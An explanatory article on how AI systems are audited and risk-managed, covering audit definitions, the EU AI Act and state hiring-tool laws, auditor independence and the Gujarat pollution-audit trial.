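# Risk auditing and risk-proofing of AI systems

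## What AI audits and risk-proofing are

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against a stated standard, ending in a reported finding. Risk-proofing is the required work of finding, reducing and documenting a system's risks before release and while the system runs. In practice the two depend on each other, since much of what an auditor examines is the test results and paperwork that risk-proofing produces.

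AI audits and risk-proofing have grown because organisations now use software to make consequential decisions. Banks use it to sort borrowers by risk, hospitals to read medical images and employers to screen job applications. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) describes hiring tools trained on data from past applicants to predict how well a new candidate would suit a job. Amazon trained one on old CVs, mostly from men, and scrapped it after it marked down CVs containing words associated with women. The company maintained that its recruiters had never relied on the scores alone. Many employers may use the same tool, so a single fault can hurt the same person's chances with each of them.

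### The five steps of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary technical standards, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria (reproduced in *Audit*, European Union Agency for Railways). *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) adds that the auditor must communicate the result to the people it concerns. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

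Suppose a supermarket chain uses a program to score CVs and interviews the high scorers. To judge the tool, the auditor first needs a standard, here a company policy that the share of women selected must be at least four-fifths of the share of men. The auditor then checks a year of logs, in which the tool selected 1,200 of 4,000 women and 3,000 of 6,000 men. Those shares are 30 per cent and 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.6, which is below the required 0.8. The auditor reports the failure, the version of the tool and the period the logs cover to the head of personnel, who suspends the tool until its developer has found and fixed the cause.

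The choice of standard also limits what an audit can find. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) retells the case of a woman with a competitive CV who could not get a job because a data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode who had an alleged criminal offence on file. Comparing selection rates for men and women would probably miss that error, but an audit against a standard of data accuracy might catch it. The standard can come from law, an organisation's own policies or a technical benchmark, but Mökander insists that it must exist before the audit.

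Some audits fit this pattern loosely. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which test a system against predefined rules, from risk audits, which are open-ended inquiries into how a system works and what could go wrong. They doubt that compliance audits alone can give adequate assurance about large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, because one model can serve so many purposes. That is a fair reason to look beyond predefined rules, but auditors still need a standard for judging whether a risk they discover is unacceptable. A risk audit that never states one produces only a list of concerns.

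### What risk-proofing leaves behind

"Risk-proofing" has no fixed legal meaning. Despite its name, a risk-proofed system still carries residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

In *AI assurance?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, treats risk as a function of how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. It found that most methods of managing risk have five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating the results. For the CV tool, the developer might list the ways the scores could harm applicants and decide that unfair treatment of career breaks matters most. It might then change how the tool reads gaps in employment, schedule a check after each update and pass its notes to the supermarket. The institute warns that identifying a risk does not ensure that anyone avoids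 it.

Some risk always remains, partly because AI systems are used so many times. If the tool has a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly rejecting any given applicant because of a mixed-up record, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such rejection among 50,000 applicants is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000, or more than 99 per cent. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) make the same point about aviation in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Engineers there hold critical systems to a failure probability of one in a billion per hour of use, but the chance of a failure still grows with the hours of use.

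Safeguards can also reduce one harm while increasing another. Raji and colleagues discuss a hypothetical tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm may break up a family and a miss may leave a child in danger. Making the tool quicker to raise an alarm reduces misses but adds false alarms. Deliberate misuse is hard to prevent for a different reason. Mökander and colleagues observe that defenders have to guard every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. The British think tank Chatham House notes that some risks become visible only once people use a system.

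People must still decide how much residual risk to accept. Makers of medical devices must reduce anticipated risks to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable, and Raji and colleagues borrow that aim for AI. Safety engineers usually define a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, but Raji and colleagues concede that no comparable thresholds existed for ethical harms such as unequal error rates between groups.

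### Audits and their neighbours

A model evaluation measures some property of a system. For example, engineers evaluate the CV tool when they count how often it ranks a qualified nurse above an unqualified one. The count becomes part of an audit when someone independent of the engineers compares it with a requirement and reports the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly uses "assessment" for any effort to determine the properties of a system or company, however informal, and "audit" only for a systematic examination by a qualified party. It also gives an audit an assurance level, which is the confidence that the audit's scope, access and methods can justify.

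An impact assessment is a written forecast, made before a system is used, of whom it may harm and how. The supermarket might bring together recruiters and disabled jobseekers and conclude that the tool could penalise people who have taken long sick leave. Chatham House describes such assessments as looking forward and audits as looking back over a period of use, but cautions that people use the terms inconsistently. A firmer difference is that an impact assessment can be useful without a verdict, while *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* treats one as essential to an effective external audit.

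Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold, comes closest to an audit. For the CV tool, someone would check the technical documents, the tests and the arrangements for managing risk against those requirements. When an independent body does the assessment, Mökander and colleagues call it an audit "by another name".

Monitoring continues after release. For example, the supermarket might chart selection rates every month and have a program raise an alert when the women's rate drops. An auditor may later use the chart as evidence or ask whether anybody responded to the alerts. Monitoring and auditing both depend on records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" for the traceable data, logs and documents that make a later check possible.

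Authors do not keep to these boundaries. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that covers both outcomes and the process behind them, from the first design onward. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of it auditing. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats audits as external scrutiny that may be part of an impact assessment. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) complain that people commonly apply the word to any empirical study of an algorithm.

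Because "audit" is used so loosely, someone buying an "audited" CV tool cannot tell whether it went through an afternoon's accuracy test or a year's investigation by outsiders. Goodman and Trehu, in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, warn of "audit washing" unless the requirements become more specific and more auditors are independent.

### Who audits, and at what level

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation it audits. In an internal audit, an organisation examines itself or commissions an audit for its own purposes, using people who are not responsible for what they check. In a customer audit, a buyer inspects its supplier, as when the supermarket examines the firm that sells it the CV tool. Independent bodies, such as certification companies and government agencies, conduct third-party audits.

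*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes a consultancy hired by the developer as a second-party auditor, whereas under ISO's scheme it could count as a third party. In the paper, only an organisation with no contract with the developer is a third party. In a plainer usage, an auditor is third-party whenever it comes from outside both the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on other people, and the effect of the fee is a separate problem. Mökander and colleagues observe that outsiders struggle to get access to internal processes, while insiders have access but may collude with the colleagues they audit.

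Audits also differ in what they examine. Mökander and colleagues propose three levels of audit for large language models, which are easy to see if the CV tool runs on another company's language model.

A governance audit examines the company that trained the model. The auditor reviews the company's management structures and quality controls, compiles a dated record of the model's development and establishes who is responsible for which failures. Auditors can draw on ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which is not specific to AI and covers how to run an audit programme and judge auditors' competence.

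A model audit tests the language model before anyone adapts it to a task. Mökander and colleagues suggest examining at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected prompts, how hard it is to extract its training data, and its truthfulness. An application audit then checks whether the CV tool's purpose is lawful, whether the tool stays within the uses the model's developer intended, and how it affects applicants over time.

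The paper argues that application audits are not enough, even though applicants meet only the tool and never the bare model, because developers can best manage some risks upstream. The hiring case supports this, since the vendor of the CV tool cannot repair another company's training data. A model audit may expose skewed data, but it cannot establish whether the supermarket discriminates, because unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. Audits at each level therefore have to inform the others. The application auditor checks whether the vendor respected the model's known limits, and logs from actual use go back to the model's developer.

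The paper proposing the scheme acknowledges that measurement is the weak point. A model can do well on a truthfulness test made up of general questions and still give false answers in a specialised field.

### Where AI auditing came from

Much of the disagreement over the word "audit" goes back to two older practices with different aims. One is testing for discrimination, which Vecchione and colleagues trace to the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of racial discrimination that no statute yet prohibited. In the 1970s, the federal housing department sponsored large studies in which testers, matched as closely as possible except for race, went looking for homes.

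Fictitious applications later replaced many live testers. In the best-known study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements, sending each employer four systematically varied CVs. Mökander reports that CVs with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to bring a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. The method isolates one cause very well, but it covers only one stage of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 such studies in which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurred after the callback. An audit of a CV tool's scores would likewise miss any bias in later interviews.

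AI auditing also grew out of accounting. Mökander dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. From the 1980s, auditors looked beyond past transactions to the processes that might get a business into trouble. The sociologist Michael Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Discrimination testers, by contrast, wanted to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. AI auditing inherited both motives, so companies that commission audits and campaigners who conduct them may expect quite different things.

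In the 2010s, researchers applied the testers' methods to online platforms. Mökander dates the academic field to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. Some researchers wrote programs that posed as users and varied one characteristic at a time, and others asked volunteers to share what a platform had shown them. Neither method needed the company's consent. Outside audits could embarrass large firms, as the Gender Shades study of face-analysis software did in 2018, but they usually happened after release, when a faulty system had already affected people.

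Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, responded in 2020 with a framework for internal audits before launch. It has five stages, each of which produces documents, and they illustrate it with an invented client that wants photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, which principles it must meet and whom it could affect.
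2. Mapping: they record who builds what, interview staff and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineer's list of how each part might fail and what would follow. For the booth, the list includes autistic customers and people from cultures with other norms about smiling.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the records of the data and the model. These show that about 78 per cent of the people in the training images were 45 or younger.
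4. Testing: they try to provoke the failures on the list, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: auditors and engineers agree on a plan to reduce the risks, such as retraining on more varied faces, or advise against the launch.

The strength of this design is that the audit happens before anyone uses the product, when the company can still change or abandon it. The cases are hypothetical, so they show how the procedure would run but give no evidence that it prevents harm. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. Without common rules, the auditors also test a product against the company's own declared principles, so a company with undemanding principles could pass its own audit.

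## What laws require before and after release

Legislators can set requirements for AI systems instead of leaving companies to audit themselves against their own principles. The European Union did so in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for high-risk systems, including tools that screen job applicants. The duties for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Several American rules on hiring tools begin sooner, but most require far less work before release.

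### The hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. According to the National Law Review's summary, they include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The supermarket's CV tool falls under employment, and most of the duties fall on its developer. A developer may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts files into folders, but must document that assessment before release and show it to national authorities on request. The developer of the CV tool could not argue this, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the same time as the Omnibus, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

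Article 9 requires the developer to manage risks throughout the product's life. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) analysed the draft of this article, and the final text keeps the same basic cycle. The developer looks for known and foreseeable risks, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and takes measures against any risk it cannot accept. It repeats the cycle until every risk is acceptable.

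The list of risks for the CV tool should include career breaks, mixed-up records and foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using scores meant for warehouse staff to choose managers. The developer must set measures and thresholds first, then test the tool against them before release.

Schuett proposes that a risk should count as "known" if the developer could learn of it with reasonable effort, for example from a public database of AI incidents. On that reading, no developer of hiring software could plead ignorance of the bias against women that Amazon found in its own tool. For "foreseeable" risks, which have not yet occurred, he suggests that the required effort should grow with the possible harm. These are one lawyer's interpretations, and the Act defines neither word. The final text also limits Article 9 to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information,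 which excludes a prejudiced interviewer at the supermarket.

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test the tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, given the tool's purpose. The developer must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and correct them. For example, a developer using old CVs that came mostly from men would need to check the data for bias against women.

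To check for bias, a developer has to know which applicants belong to which group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, though not sex. The Omnibus lets developers process such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The developer must control access to the sensitive data, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It may not let other parties have the data, a ban that, read literally, could also cover outside auditors. The European Union extended the permission to deployers such as the supermarket, but gave them no new duty to look for bias.

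If the CV tool runs on another company's language model, its developer depends on that company for much of this evidence. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two that specifies the information, technical access and other help the tool's developer needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaching this duty punishable by a fine. The agreement should at least state the model's known limits.

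### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Before selling the CV tool, the developer must put it through a conformity assessment under Article 43. For this kind of system, the developer does the assessment itself, and no outside examination is required before sale. The developer checks its quality management against the Act, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that EU product law requires, and registers the tool in an EU database.

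Some other systems need a notified body, which is an independent assessor that a national authority has approved for the task.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other Annex III uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
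| AI in products with their own EU safety law, such as many medical devices | Whoever that product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself force a manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product's own law allows self-assessment under official standards, the manufacturer may still self-assess, but the standards it applies must also cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already assess such products may temporarily assess their AI components as well, provided they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Machinery is handled separately because the Omnibus moved most of its AI requirements into the machinery regulation.

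This division reflects the history of product regulation more than the number of people a system can harm. A medical device that contains AI may need an outside assessor because devices of its class already needed one. A hiring tool that rejects thousands of applicants a year does not need one, because recruitment software had no such requirement before the Act. Any independent check the Act requires for the hiring tool happens after release, and there may never be one.

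### Duties once the tool is on sale

Under Article 72, the developer must collect and analyse evidence of how the tool performs for as long as people use it. The developer follows a written plan, gathers data from deployers and other sources, and uses the results to check that the tool still complies. If the supermarket reports a drop in its monthly selection rate for women, for example, the developer uses that finding in the Article 9 process. Schuett points out that this process also covers unintended uses and misuses that nobody could have foreseen, once monitoring has given the developer evidence of them.

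The Omnibus loosened this part of the Act. The Commission was to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start to apply to hiring tools. The European Union presents the change as a way to let developers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. Authorities and auditors will find it harder to compare developers' plans as a result.

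Deployers must also write an impact assessment covering fundamental rights if they are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, or users of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council that bought the CV tool would have to write one, but the supermarket would not.

### Late standards and older systems

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" but doesn't specify how many older applicants a test set needs. The European standards organisations are supposed to fill in such details. Once the EU publishes a reference to one of their standards in its Official Journal, authorities assume that a developer who follows the standard has met the matching requirement. This is called a "presumption of conformity".

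In 2023 Schuett wrote that no such standards existed for AI risk management and that drafting them might take several years. The first draft standard for the Act, which covers quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026 legislators still gave late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as their reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. In that case, developers of hiring tools would have to interpret the requirements on their own. Developers of biometric systems would lose the self-assessment route, which depends on official standards or on substitute specifications from the Commission.

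Older systems may be exempt from the duties for years. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if the developer significantly changes its design after the start date. One earlier sale is enough to qualify, so if the developer lawfully sold a single copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design to new customers without a conformity assessment. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many products, but the rule also gives developers a reason to delay major redesigns, including those that would make a tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

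### Colorado replaces assessments with individual rights

The United States has no comparable federal statute for private employers, although ordinary discrimination law applies whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. Colorado came closest to the European approach with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to write impact assessments. The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces it from 1 January 2027 and does not require impact assessments or audits. The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which also lay behind the EU's delay.

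The new law gives rights to people affected by a decision. Suppose the CV tool gives a Colorado applicant a low score and the supermarket rejects her. The supermarket must already have announced its use of the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the rejection, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how she can find out more. She may have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not the score. She may also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the underlying evidence without deferring to the tool.

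The developer must tell the supermarket what the tool is for, what categories of data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

These rights would help the woman in Mökander's example, whom a program confused with a stranger accused of a crime. They would do much less about a tool that selects women at 0.6 times the rate of men, because a rejected applicant sees only her own file and nobody is required to calculate the ratio.

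Enforcement may also be weak. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties and, until 2030, must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation if it can still be fixed. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the work in 2026–27, enough for less than half of one full-time post. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, but they can still bring claims under existing discrimination law. Courts hearing those claims must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. This liability may encourage more testing than the disclosure rules do.

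The Colorado attorney general's office released interim draft rules on 6 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that businesses would see final rules only shortly before the start date and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The office had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, published in May by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the federal government has also applied pressure, with a July proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state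 had already repealed.

### California, Illinois and the federal agencies

California's rules on automated decisions also begin on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado covers one whose output has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. If the supermarket rejects low scorers automatically, both states' rules can apply. If a recruiter who understands the scores reads every CV and has the power to disregard the scores, California's rules do not apply, but Colorado's probably do. California also exempts businesses below certain size and data thresholds, whereas Colorado covers even small firms and non-profits.

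California's rules normally require an employer to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a human. An exception covers tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to rely on the exception therefore has good reason to test the tool and keep the results.

Another part of the same privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, comes closer to risk-proofing. A business must write a risk assessment before it starts using automated technology for a significant decision such as hiring. For uses that began before the rules took effect, it has until the end of 2027. The assessment weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy. From April 2028, businesses must send the state's privacy agency summary information with an executive's attestation.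 They must submit the full assessment only if the agency or the attorney general asks for it.

Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, even unintentionally. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. The amendment requires no audit or impact assessment. Employers still have reason to test their tools, because they are liable for discriminatory results, but the law largely leaves the method and record-keeping to them. New York City, by contrast, requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools.

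Federal agencies have stricter instructions for their own systems. In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which can include software that screens applicants for federal jobs. The practices include testing before use, a written impact assessment, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had to stop using systems that did not comply, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers. The memorandum imposes no duties on private employers that use the same software.

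Many organisations instead use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work under four headings: govern (assign responsibility), map (establish the context and possible harms), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). A statute can give the framework legal weight by referring to it. Colorado's 2024 law, since repealed, offered a defence to companies that followed it. Schuett observes that in Europe the framework can serve as a rough guide, but following it does not give a developer a presumption of conformity.

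### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, counts hiring as a "high-impact" use of AI. Businesses that offer AI systems for high-impact uses must plan how to manage risks, explain results and protect users, and must arrange human oversight. They need only make an effort to assess the effects on people's basic rights. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

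Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and is closer to the European scheme. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. The government lists which of them need an outside assessor, and developers may assess the rest themselves. The government can therefore start requiring outside assessment of hiring tools by changing the list.

### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

None of these laws sets a numerical limit for acceptable risk. Under Article 9 of the EU Act, the developer must bring the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, down to an acceptable level. It must first remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information they need. Schuett explains that the developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and documents its decision. For the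 CV tool, the company that profits from the sale makes this decision, and no outsider has to approve it. A national authority can disagree later. If it finds that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it can order changes even if the system complies with the Act.

Other laws let the organisation that uses the system judge whether the risk is acceptable. California requires a business to compare benefits with risks, though the business may get the benefits while applicants bear the risks. A US federal agency must record in its impact assessment that it accepts the remaining risk. NIST deliberately set no level of risk tolerance in its framework. A court may make the judgement in a discrimination case, but only after someone has been harmed.

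The supermarket's tool selected 1,200 women. At the men's rate it would have selected 2,000, but the supermarket's four-fifths policy requires only 1,600, so a tool could pass while selecting 400 fewer women than it would at equal rates. Engineers can calculate that number, but they have no special expertise in judging whether it is tolerable. If a technical standard one day sets such a threshold, the committee that drafts it will be making a decision about fairness.

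### Kaminski's objection and the case for risk regulation

In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Margot Kaminski argues that risk regulation can make policy decisions look like technical ones. It works best on harms that are easy to count and tends to overlook others, along with the marginalised people who often suffer them. It usually assumes that people will adopt the technology and tries to fix it, even when it may be better not to use it. It also rarely compensates the injured, and the light form common in AI law lacks the feedback that victims' lawsuits provide about unexpected harms.

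In the developer's risk file, the applicant with the mixed-up record is part of an error rate, perhaps one in 10,000. The developer may judge in good faith that this rate is acceptable, but the error may leave her without work for months. The EU Act lets her complain to an authority and ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but she would have to seek any compensation under other laws.

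The case for risk regulation starts from the fact that individuals often cannot see the harm. Kaminski herself grants that AI arguably strains the traditional model of liability, in which an injured person sues afterwards. In the supermarket's case, 800 fewer women got through than would have at the men's rate, yet no rejected woman could easily prove that she was one of the 800, or even know about the gap unless someone with the full logs had calculated it. A developer that has to test before release can find the pattern before anyone loses an interview, whereas a lawsuit comes years later, if at all.

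That reply is strong where the harm is a measurable pattern, but weaker against the complaint that some uses should not exist, because testing how well a system works assumes the use is acceptable. The EU answered part of that complaint by banning some uses outright, including most systems that infer workers' emotions. Compulsory testing and correction rights also address different failures, so neither can replace the other. Group-level tests would miss the woman with the mixed-up record, while Colorado's new law lets her challenge the error but doesn't require anyone to look for the 800.

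## Who carries out audits and who pays for them

Few auditors have both the full logs and the freedom to report what is in them. They would need both to find and disclose that 800 women are missing from the supermarket's interview list.

### What each kind of auditor can see

| Auditor | What it usually sees | Who pays | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Records, staff and software, as far as management allows | The audited company | Managers or the board |
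| Accounting or specialist firm | Whatever the contract provides | Usually the audited company | The client |
| Non-profit evaluator | What the developer agrees to show | Donors, governments or the developer | The developer, and the public if the terms allow |
| Government body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | The authority itself, which may be able to act on them |
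| Academics and journalists | Public outputs, volunteers' data and leaks | Universities, grants and news organisations | The public |
| Affected people | Their own case | Themselves | The company, an authority or the press |

An internal team at the supermarket could read every log and ask recruiters whether they ever overrule a score. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies may call such a team independent because it has some operational separation from the people who build the product. That separation is more valuable if the team reports to the board, because it can then raise problems without going through the head of personnel, who may have chosen the tool. Whoever the team reports to, the supermarket decides whether anyone outside learns of the findings.

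Accounting firms have long checked records and controls, and specialist firms employ people who can test models. Both work under contract, so a client can limit the audit to one version of an AI tool or one month of logs. A non-profit evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it may still need the developer's permission to test the next model. Anthropic, which develops large language models, proposed in June 2026 that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and should generally be free to publish criticism of it.

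Public bodies can demand answers where the law gives them the power. In the 1980s, American Airlines supplied other airlines with a booking program that listed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the case in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of a draft bill. When Congress investigated, the airline's president did not deny the practice and called it the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system.

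The committee observes that audits of AI systems have often followed investigative journalism or public outcry. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. Users could spot the bias because anyone could post photos and compare the results. Rejected job applicants see only their own files, so they would have to pool their cases before they could spot a similar bias.

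### When a company chooses its own auditor

Suppose the developer of the CV tool asks five firms to quote for an audit. An auditor has to make many choices on which honest people differ, such as which months of logs to include and how to count applicants who withdrew. If each firm independently had a one-in-five chance of passing the tool, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. A developer who can sense in advance which firm would pass the tool will hire that firm, and the tool will pass without anyone having lied.

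Once hired, an audit firm paid by the company it audits is under further pressure to be lenient, because a harsh report may lose it next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

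Auditors also have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's books. But the risk of collapse did not stop the firm from approving them.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence by who controls the auditor. Self-review is the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line. Next is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work today. In the highest grade, another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

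*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several safeguards from finance and information security: public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a cooling-off period for staff who move between auditor and client. It also recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit. These rules deal adequately with auditors' other interests in the client, but they do not change who picks the auditor.

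An auditor that uses AI to do the checking may lack independence if that AI runs on the same language model as the system it examines, because the two may miss the same faults. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of faults that each misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). If each misses 10 per cent and the misses are uncorrelated, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, the share rises to 5.5 per cent, and the second check catches less than half of the faults the first one misses, instead of 90 per cent.

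### The Gujarat trial

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide the most direct evidence on whether an auditor's incentives change its findings. Starting in 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state's Pollution Control Board.

The formal rules were strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

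Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a trial in 2009 and 2010 that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
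- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of those plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that only 41 per cent were. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants in the narrow range between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where back-checks found only 19 per cent. The auditors seem to have invented readings that would pass without attracting attention.

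Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut that false reporting by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, puts the drop at 28 per cent.

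Most of the drop in pollution came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. The average drop also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

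The four changes came as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and an auditor could still win business by being lenient if assignment were not random. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. In 2015 the board extended random assignment across the state, using software that leaves officials no say in who audits whom.

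### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they believe every third-party audit market has the same underlying conflict of interest. Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they could lose their certificates, so there is little reason to expect that certificates alone would keep AI auditors honest.

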